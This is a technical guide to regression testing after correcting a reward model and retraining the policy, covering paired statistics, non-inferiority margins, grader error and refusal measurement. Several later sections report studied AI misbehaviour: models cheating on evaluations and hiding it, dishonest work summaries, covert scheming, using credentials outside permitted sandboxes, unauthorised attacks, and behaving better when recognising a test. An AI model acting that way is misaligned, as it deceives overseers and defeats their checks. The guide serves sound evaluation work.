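In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided version of this test to check whether compressing a language model had damaged it. Storing some of Llama 3.1 8B's intermediate values at lower precision lowered accuracy by 0.79 points on 25,282 questions. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002, whereas treating the two scores as independent would have given a z of only about 1.8.

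Official guidance on error bars is recent and fairly general. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov. A regression test needs more than an error bar on each score, because the standard error of the paired difference also depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing that correlation along with the difference and its standard error.

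### Negative flips

The 90 losses are negative flips, a term that *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used for items that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the idea to language models and proposed a fixed set of critical cases, as in software testing. Both papers define the negative flip rate as the share of all items that are negative flips, which is 4.5% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items that the old model got right instead, which gives 5.6%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which is 90 of 430, or 21%.

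A high flip rate doesn't prove that a model has got worse. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, rounding errors flipped 1.3% of its answers between right and wrong. Moving it to different hardware flipped 2.7%. One compressed version flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points because more of its answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

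Sheng and Lu counted negative flips in real updates of open language models. In five of these updates, the old version had solved 43 to 125 problems in one coding test, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those. The old model's confidence only partly explained which answers flipped, and explained less on harder tasks, so retesting only the items on which its confidence was low would miss some losses.

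Kübler and colleagues saved test time by dropping 5,604 of 12,032 questions because their results never changed over ten slightly randomised runs. The remaining questions contained 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. This shortcut is riskier for a correction, which deliberately changes scores and could change results that had always been stable. A developer who uses it should keep a random sample of the stable questions.

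### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no regression"

Suppose the developer had used only 500 comparisons, and the corrected model lost 23 and gained 15. The estimated loss is 1.6 points, slightly larger than before, but the p-value is about 0.19. A rule that stops the developer only for a significant loss is therefore easier to pass with fewer comparisons.

A drop in a safety test score can be noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on correct medical advice, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.1% to 78.6%. The test had only 35 requests, so this 8.5-point drop was within the noise. In Kaplan's comparisons, the smallest change that a test of that size could reliably detect ranged from 11 to 23 points.

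A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The correction passes only if the whole confidence interval excludes any loss as large as the limit set in advance, called the margin. For the 2,000 comparisons, the 95% interval is −1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.61, or about −2.7 to −0.3 points. With a margin of 2 points, the correction fails even though the estimated loss is only 1.5, because a loss of 2.7 points is still plausible.

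Significance and acceptability are separate questions, and all four combinations can occur:

| 95% interval for the change | Significant loss? | Meets a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
| −2.7 to −0.3 | Yes | No |
| −1.6 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| −4.0 to +0.8 | No | No |
| −0.9 to +0.7 | No | Yes |

Missing the margin doesn't prove that the loss exceeds 2 points. For that, the whole interval would have to lie below −2.

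Drug regulators have used such margins for decades, and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives rules that carry over well. It strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after seeing the data. It also rejects choosing a margin just because a trial of feasible size could meet it. If the developer can run only 200 comparisons, they can't show that any loss is within a 2-point margin, and widening the margin to 6 points doesn't solve the problem.

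The agency also warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Bad labels have the same effect on a reward model test. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, a true loss of 3 points appears as 1.8. Adding comparisons makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. Kaplan checked sensitivity by deliberately damaging models with known shares of harmful training data and confirming that the test detected the change. A developer can do the same kind of check by reversing some training labels for a spare copy of the reward model. If the slice doesn't detect that damage, a pass for the real correction is little evidence that it caused no loss.

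The number of comparisons needed depends on the margin and the flip rate, which here counts both losses and gains:

comparisons ≈ 6.2 × flip rate / margin²

With a 10% flip rate and a 2-point margin, this gives about 1,550, which is why slice 3 of the length plan has 1,600. With the factor of 6.2, a correction with no true loss has an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true loss of 2 points has a 5% chance. A correction with a true loss of 1 point would pass only about a third of the time, even though that loss is within the margin. The European draft's usual standard allows only a 2.5% chance of a false pass, which raises the factor to 7.8.

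### A small safety slice among ten

On a safety slice of 200 comparisons, suppose the corrected model loses 14 and gains 4, an estimated loss of 5 points. The chi-squared approximation is poor with only 18 flips, but the exact probability is easy to calculate. A fair coin tossed 18 times would split 14–4 or more unevenly, in either direction, 3.1% of the time.

By itself, this would count as significant at the usual 5% level. But if the developer tested ten slices and none had really changed, the chance that at least one would reach that level is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten and requires a p-value below 0.005, so the safety slice would no longer count as significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two less strict methods, but neither is likely to help here. Holm's method applies the same 0.005 threshold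 to the smallest p-value and loosens it for the others only if that one passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, and it would flag this slice only if at least seven of the ten had similarly low p-values.

The slice's 95% interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a loss of about 1, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the slice is fine. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but misses more real losses, which is usually a bad tradeoff for safety.

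Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, calls for the adjustment when success on any one of several outcomes would be enough to approve a drug, because each extra outcome adds another chance of a false success. No adjustment is needed if the drug has to succeed on every outcome. A release rule that requires every slice to meet its margin likewise needs no adjustment, though adjusted p-values are still useful for deciding which slices to report as damaged.

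Requiring every slice to pass makes it harder to approve a good correction. In an FDA example, two independent outcomes each have an 80% chance of success, so the chance of succeeding on both is 64%. With ten such slices, the chance of passing all ten would be 11%. Raising that to 80% would require about a 98% chance on each slice, which takes roughly 2.2 times as many comparisons.

Pooling the slices avoids multiple tests but can hide a loss in one slice. If the other nine slices have 70 losses and 70 gains between them, the total is 84 losses against 74 gains, with a p-value above 0.4. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling works best when a loss is spread across tasks. For a loss in a single task, they recommend simulating how bad the worst task would look by chance.

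For the safety slice, the developer should collect more comparisons and analyse the new ones separately. The first 200 drew attention because the loss looked large, so chance probably exaggerated it. Kaplan, for example, found a loss of about 18 points in a preliminary run, but it shrank to 12 on new questions. It therefore makes sense to plan for a smaller loss. At the same flip rate, about 800 new comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss. This second test needs no adjustment for ten slices, because the developer chose the slice before seeing the new data.

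Weighting errors by harm is also reasonable, but it doesn't add evidence. Suppose three of the 14 losses involve severe harm and count ten times as much as the other flips. The weighted losses are 41 and the weighted gains are 4. The developer can test this imbalance by randomly relabelling the 18 flips as losses or gains many times and counting how often the result is at least as lopsided. Kübler and colleagues recommend this method, called a permutation test, for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. The p-value is 0.015, which is still above the 0.005 threshold. The result also depends mainly on three comparisons, and all three would be losses by chance one time in eight. The developer should set the weights before seeing any results and include more severe cases in the new comparisons, and someone should read the three severe losses whatever the p-value.

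### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a retrained policy gives no dangerous answer in 300 trials. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A failure rate of up to 1% is therefore plausible. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests a day could have 10,000 daily failures.

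If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if one fails. The trials must also be independent and resemble the requests of interest. Three hundred paraphrases of ten prompts provide much less evidence than 300 separate prompts.

Showing that a rare failure has become more common is harder still. If a correction triples the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the developer needs about 7,800 trials of each version to detect the change 80% of the time. Running both versions on the same prompts helps little unless they fail on the same ones. Prompts designed to provoke the failure raise both rates and make a difference easier to detect, but the results no longer show how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

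### Related comparisons

All these calculations treat the comparisons as independent. Suppose the 2,000 comparisons are really 400 prompts with five comparisons each, and the correction tends to damage or improve all the comparisons on a prompt together. The variance then grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of comparisons per prompt and ρ is the correlation, within a prompt, of the changes from the old model to the new one. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The p-value rises from 0.014 to about 0.07, and the 95% interval widens to about −3.1 to +0.1. What looked like a clear loss is now uncertain, and the 2-point margin is even further from being met.

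Clustering can have a much larger effect in real tests. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared ways of choosing 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the score from one draw to another was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The effect is smaller when results within a cluster are less correlated. The correlation was about 0.74 within the maths templates, but typically below 0.05 for programming tasks from the same software project.

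A common remedy is to resample whole prompts instead of individual comparisons when calculating the interval, as Kaplan did with groups of paraphrases. This works poorly with few groups. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. For a slice built from ten seed prompts, writing more seed prompts is better than writing more variants. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for clustered data.

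### Variation between training runs

Refitting a reward model involves random choices, such as the order of the training data, so a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and found that scores for the same response typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a 20-point scale. Part of this was a harmless constant offset, and the gaps between preferred and rejected responses varied less, hardly at all on reasoning questions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble in which only the scoring layers were trained, on top of a frozen language model, so refitting whole models might produce more variation.

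Policies also vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the same fine-tuning could give a small Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs on a 1,000-item test was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. Kaplan's repeated runs, by contrast, agreed within their error bars.

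The number of refits to test depends on what the developer wants to know. If they will train a policy against one refitted reward model, the paired test on that model is the right one. To attribute the loss to the correction rather than the seed, they need refits with several seeds. Suppose five seeds lose 1.5, 0.2, 2.4, 0.9 and 1.0 points. The average loss is 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.2 for these 2,000 comparisons. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about other comparisons. The control that refits on ordinary data needs the same number of seeds. An edit to the scores has no seed, so variation between seeds doesn't arise until the developer retrains the policy.

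A trained policy's answers also vary from sample to sample. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated evaluations, with the worst instability on tests of only 30 or 40 questions. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Lowering the sampling temperature to make answers more repeatable is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour being tested. Sampling more answers from one trained policy doesn't show how another training run would turn out.

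### Errors by automated graders

When a language model grades a policy's responses, its mistakes distort the failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation:

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good responses it wrongly marks as failures. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true failure rate of 2% appears as 6.7%. If a correction doubles the true rate to 4%, the observed rate rises only to 8.4%, an increase of about a quarter. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's errors from a set of responses with known labels, then uses those estimates to calculate the true rate from the observed one. The confidence interval for the true rate must also include the uncertainty in those estimates.

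If the grader makes the same kinds of error on both versions, those errors largely cancel out in the comparison. In Kaplan's experiments, the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. But a correction can change the grader's error rate. For example, if the grader tends to mark short answers as incomplete, a length correction that shortens answers might raise its false positive rate (the share of good answers it marks as failures) from 5% to 7%. The observed failure rate would then rise by about 2 points even if the policy were no worse.

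*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) shows that averaging repeated grades of the same answer reduces a grader's random errors but leaves its systematic ones. Adding test items doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of grader and grading prompt, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). The developer should have people label a random sample of responses from both the old and the new policy, without knowing which policy produced each one, and estimate the grader's error rates separately for each policy.

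## Testing the retrained model's behaviour and safety

After the corrected reward model passes its tests, the developer retrains the policy against it. Those tests scored only existing responses, and the new policy's responses may differ from the old policy's in ways that no stored comparison covers.

The developer runs the old and retrained policies on the same prompts, with the same tools, sampling settings, graders and system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). The developer has to rerun the old policy even if earlier results exist, because a change in the grader or the tools since then would look like a change in the model.

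### The behavioural suite

| Area | What to measure | How to grade it | Corrections that endanger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of maths, coding and knowledge tasks solved | Answer keys and software tests | Length penalties, which can cut out steps of working |
| Calibration | Match between stated confidence and accuracy | Answer keys | Penalties on hedging or length |
| Honest reporting | Reports that omit or invent part of the work | Comparison with the log of the model's actions | Length penalties |
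| Sycophancy | Effect of the user's opinion on the answer, when the user is right and when the user is wrong | Answer keys | Flattery corrections that penalise all agreement |
| Refusals | Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless ones that resemble them | A language model, checked by people | Safety fixes, and length penalties, since refusals are short |
| Long conversations | Conversations with at least one failure | A grader that reads the whole conversation | Any correction fitted to single exchanges |
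| Tasks with tools | Tasks completed, unsafe actions, actions without permission | Rules that inspect each action | Length penalties, and safety fixes trained only on chat |

Capability is the easiest area to grade, but checking answers against a key doesn't show how the model reached them. Anthropic lowered its Claude Opus 4.6 model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts online, from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better detection method flagged three more unintended solutions. The change was small, but a shortcut that only one of two versions finds will distort the comparison between them. After a length correction, developers should also record how much each version writes before answering, since a drop in maths scores may come from shorter working.

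Calibration can get worse while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old policy answers 500 questions, 300 with a stated confidence of 90% and 200 with 60%, and gets 270 and 120 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. The new policy answers 450 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%, and gets 360 and 30 right. Both policies are right 78% of the time, but the new one is right on only 80% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all answers, and here it rises from 0 to 9 points. A length correction could easily cause this, because expressions of doubt make answers longer and the new policy may drop them.

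To grade honest reporting, the grader needs the log of what the model did, because a report that leaves out a failed test reads as well as a complete one. Asking the model is less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating. When asked, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Rates of dishonest reporting vary widely between models. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

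To test for sycophancy, the developer can ask the model each question three times: with no opinion from the user, with a wrong one and with a right one. If the old policy's accuracy is 80%, 60% and 95% in these conditions, and the new policy's is 80%, 75% and 82%, the correction has reduced the accuracy lost to wrong opinions from 20 points to 5, but it has also reduced the accuracy gained from right ones from 15 points to 2. The new policy often ignores users who supply a correct fact, which the developer would miss by testing only with wrong opinions.

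### Refusals need two rates

Suppose the old policy refuses 92% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless requests that resemble them, and the new one refuses 96% and 9%. The new policy may be better at telling the two apart, or it may just refuse more readily. A measure from signal detection theory can help distinguish these explanations:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

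Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The old policy scores 1.41 + 1.75 = 3.16, and the new one scores 1.75 + 1.34 = 3.09. So the new policy is no better at telling the requests apart and just has a lower threshold for refusing. The calculation is a rough guide because it assumes that the inclination to refuse follows a normal curve of equal width for both kinds of request.

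Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests users send. If they send 10,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones for every 200 harmful requests, the new policy refuses 8 more harmful requests and 500 more harmless ones.

The grader should also read the rest of a response that contains a refusal, because some responses decline and then give the dangerous details. Others decline properly but leave out something the user needs. For example, a length correction could remove the sentence that points someone in crisis to a helpline. The developer should also run the suite with and without the product's system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, so testing only the chat product may overstate how safely the model behaves for programmers who use it without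 those instructions.

### Conversations and tools

Small changes in the failure rate per turn add up over a long conversation. If a policy fails independently on 1% of turns, 33% of 40-turn conversations will contain at least one failure. At 1.5% per turn, 45% will. A test of single exchanges would need thousands of prompts to detect that half-point change.

Developers commonly run such tests in two ways. One is to replay a stored conversation and have each policy write the next reply, which gives paired results. But the old policy probably wrote the earlier replies, so the test doesn't show whether the new one would have led the conversation somewhere else. The other is to have a second language model simulate the user and respond to each reply. This reveals problems that build up gradually, but the results are noisier because the two policies end up in different conversations.

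For tasks with tools, the grader should check what the model does as well as what it writes. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes Agent-SafetyBench, a public suite of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and others can be done either safely or unsafely. The last group is especially useful because a policy can't pass it by refusing everything or by doing whatever completes the task. The developer should also count actions the model takes without asking. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this was one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold the model.

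A low count of unsafe actions can be misleading if the policy rarely acts. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested Command R 7B, a small model. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### How recent models compare with their predecessors

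Developers publish many such comparisons in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares it with Sonnet 4.6. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card on the blog thezvi, and the analyst firm Futurum summarises the GPT-6 card in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds capability results.

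| New model and predecessor | Better | Worse | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 | Refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably; less hallucination and sycophancy | Refuses more harmless cybersecurity requests; slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 | Fewer failed and borderline responses on elections | Some responses on reducing harm are longer and more detailed than is desirable | Anthropic |
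| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | About half as many serious misalignment flags in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks | More likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations | Futurum, Mint |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra | 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work | Omits known obstacles from its reports more often; jailbreak resistance fell before OpenAI adjusted it | OpenAI, thezvi |

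Each new model got better in some areas and worse in others. For GPT-6 Astra, one result improved and the other got worse, which can happen when one test covers ordinary work and the other covers rare, serious actions.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one correction, because successive models usually differ in many other ways. A developer testing a length correction can isolate its effect by changing only the reward. If the results lead to a further change, such as OpenAI's adjustment of refusal boundaries after the drop in jailbreak resistance, that change is also a correction, so the developer has to run the harmless requests again.

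### Graders that share the reward model's biases

Developers can't use an answer key to grade tact or to decide whether a partial answer to a risky request gives away too much, so they often use a language model as the grader. If the grader shares a bias with the reward model, it will give high scores to the responses that the policy has learned to produce by exploiting that bias.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the reward model's score and the grader's score each equal true quality plus an error, where the two errors have the same typical size and correlation ρ. Training favours responses that the reward model overrates. If training raises the reward model's error by 2.5 points, the grader's error rises by about ρ × 2.5 on average. If true quality has fallen by 0.5, a grader with independent errors will show that fall, but a grader with ρ = 0.8 will show a gain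 of 1.5, because −0.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.5.

A grader that overrates confident falsehoods may agree with people 95% of the time when such answers are rare, and do much worse on a policy that produces them often. High agreement with people on the old policy's responses therefore doesn't show that the grader is reliable on the new policy's, and testing on more prompts won't correct its bias.

The grader's errors are likely to correlate with the reward model's when both come from the same base model or were trained on the same preference data. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour text from their own lineage, which is a reason to choose a grader from another family. Scores from a grader that still favours long answers can also show a regression that isn't there.

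The developer can check whether the grader shares the reward model's biases by giving it the same matched pairs used to test the reward model. If the grader passes a confident answer and fails a hedged version with the same content, its verdicts on calibration are unreliable. This check only covers biases the developer already suspects, so people also have to grade a sample of real responses.

Most of that sample should come from responses that the grader passed, because those include the failures it missed. Say the grader passes 1,940 of 2,000 responses and fails 60. People check all 60 and find that 48 are real failures. They also check 200 of the passes and find 6 failures, or 3%, which suggests about 58 among all 1,940. The true failure rate is then about 5.3%, rather than the 3% implied by the grader's results, and the grader caught fewer than half of the failures. With only 6 found,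 the number missed could plausibly be from about 20 to 125, so the developer may need a larger sample. The sample should include the responses with the highest reward scores, where exploitation is most likely.

The reward model may have learned its biases from human labellers, and reviewers who work quickly may prefer the same confident or padded answers. Reviewers need reference answers, sources and enough time to check claims.

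Comparing a language model's labels with another model's is weaker evidence of accuracy than comparing them with human labels. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to identify refusals and compared its labels with Claude Fable 5's on 538 examples. The labels matched on 97.4%, but both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes. UK AISI tested its cheating detector on examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases the detector missed. UK AISI treats the detector's counts of cheating as lower bounds.

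Changing the grader between versions also makes their scores hard to compare. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic rated 94% of Claude Mythos Preview's responses appropriate, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. A summary on the site hugobowne links the improvement to updated graders that check for referral to crisis services. Without regrading the older model's conversations, nobody can tell how much of a gain like this comes from the model.

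### Fixes that work in chat but not with tools

A model can refuse every harmful request in chat tests and still carry out the same requests when it has tools. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 384 harmful requests per model in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and versions where the model could call tools, such as a tool that changes a student's grade. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to check the calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or inventing an approval.

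| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, share that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama look equally safe in chat. When given tools, Qwen made unsafe calls on about 150 of the requests it had refused in chat, and Llama on about 67. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt made these calls less frequent in all five models but didn't eliminate them in any.

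Access to tools may not explain the whole gap, because the tool versions also had different wording and named specific tools. The rules also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, so a few of the unsafe calls may be false alarms. But *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) also found that tool use made failed refusals more common, in models that accept images as well as text. The rate rose in every model on every dataset, by 5.7 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate without tools, 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them.

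Training a model to refuse harmful requests in chat can also reduce its harmful tool calls, but not reliably. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot that trained models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data. The rate of harmful tool calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo 12B, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three models kept at least 94.9% of their harmless calls. Results for other models were inconclusive, and each run used only one random seed. A developer who corrects refusals in chat therefore has to test tool use directly.

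The share in the table above can be misleading when comparing two versions of a policy, because a correction changes which requests the share covers. For example, out of 100 harmful requests, the old policy might refuse 60 in chat but make unsafe calls on 12 of those (20%), and on 30 of the other 40. The new policy might refuse 90 but make unsafe calls on 27 of those (30%), and on 8 of the other 10. The share rises from 20% to 30% while the total number of unsafe calls falls from 42 to 35, so the developer should report both.

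### Tests that resemble the correction's training data

A correction looks most successful on material like the data that taught it. Suppose a developer corrects flattery with examples in which users propose wrong answers to maths problems, and then gets these illustrative results:

| Test | Old policy fails | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| New maths problems from the same template | 20% | 1% |
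| Maths problems that another team wrote | 20% | 5% |
| Users who want praise for a weak business plan | 20% | 16% |

The policy has barely changed on the business plans, even though the average failure rate drops from 20% to about 7%. Real requests probably resemble the last row more than the first, so the developer should report each row separately and give the most weight to the tests furthest from the training data.

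Readers of published results need to know how the tests relate to training, but reports don't always include this information. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it six days later to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. The revision also clarified how training related to the honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Futurum reports that Astra exploited honeypots much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't judge how far that improvement extends without knowing whether Astra was trained on similar situations.

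One remedy is to have people who didn't build the correction write the tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their own internal safety tests on each other's released models. A smaller developer can get some of the benefit by having another team write tests from the list of behaviours to protect, without seeing the training examples.

### Models that recognise the test

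Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can make two versions look different when their behaviour in real use is the same. The observed failure rate is a mixture:

observed rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

where a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Say both versions misbehave in 1% of runs when aware and 10% when unaware. If the old version recognises 20% of tests and the new one 80%, the observed rate falls from 8.2% to 2.8%. Even if the new version's unaware rate had doubled to 20%, its observed rate would be only 4.8%, so a serious regression would look like an improvement.

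The best-documented example is a study of training against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with OpenAI to train the models o3 and o4-mini to read and apply written rules against covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They then ran 26 evaluations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) adds that these contained more than 180 environments and that different researchers had built them independently of the training environments.

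| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Stated awareness of being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The increase in stated awareness is too small to explain the drop in covert actions. Even if every o3 run with stated awareness before training had involved a covert action, 10.7% of all runs would still have involved a covert action without stated awareness. That is 11% of the runs in which o3 didn't mention a test. After training, the corresponding rate is at most 0.4%. If both sets of figures cover the same runs, covert actions fell steeply even in runs where o3's reasoning never mentioned a test.

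It is not known how often o3 recognised a test without writing it down. When the researchers removed references to testing from o3's written reasoning, covert actions increased, and when they added such references, covert actions decreased. This showed that awareness of being tested affects o3's behaviour, but the researchers can't make the same edit to awareness that never appears in the reasoning.

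The training had a smaller effect on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where it reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. That is a 55% reduction, compared with 97% for o3's covert actions. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. It doesn't fully understand the gap but names evaluation awareness as one possible factor.

Awareness has grown since then, and a correction can increase it even without targeting safety. Apollo Research compared early and late checkpoints from a run that trained only capabilities, and found that the model's stated awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, given such awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

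*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in December 2026, finds that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Considering the possibility doesn't mean the model concluded it was being evaluated, but at that rate only about 20 of every 500 runs would contain no such reasoning. If none of those 20 showed a failure, the true failure rate in runs without such reasoning could still be as high as 14%.

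The same model did well on a test of misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Its outputs also included suspicions of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Some of the improvement may be real, but we can't tell how much from these two results.

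How often a model mentions being tested is an imperfect measure of whether it knows it is being tested. In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned being tested less often, although other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that two measures of awareness moved in opposite directions for that later model. Training a model to stop mentioning tests may only make its awareness harder to detect.

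A model's belief that it is being tested doesn't always improve its behaviour. AISI investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had no part in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated recreations of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such failures as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that the situation is a simulation. A developer running regression tests therefore shouldn't discard a failure just because the model's reasoning mentions a test.

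### Separating a real improvement from a change confined to tests

The most direct evidence comes from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes having different models continue a fixed set of real conversations, with identifying details removed, from the same point in each. For tasks with tools, another language model simulates the tool responses using records of the original session. This lets the developer compare the original and retrained models in the same realistic situations. Inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal to the model that it is being tested, so the developer should check whether the results match behaviour in live use.

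In one such check by OpenAI, models that often reasoned about graders and oversight unexpectedly respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production. If that holds more generally, tests can rank two versions correctly even when the failure rates they measure are wrong. But a developer shouldn't rely on the ranking when awareness differs sharply between the versions, as the example with 20% and 80% shows.

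The developer can also vary how recognisable the test is. If the new policy's advantage shrinks as the test becomes more realistic, part of that advantage probably depends on the model recognising the test. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. It also uses other evidence, because it may be underestimating how often its models recognise tests.

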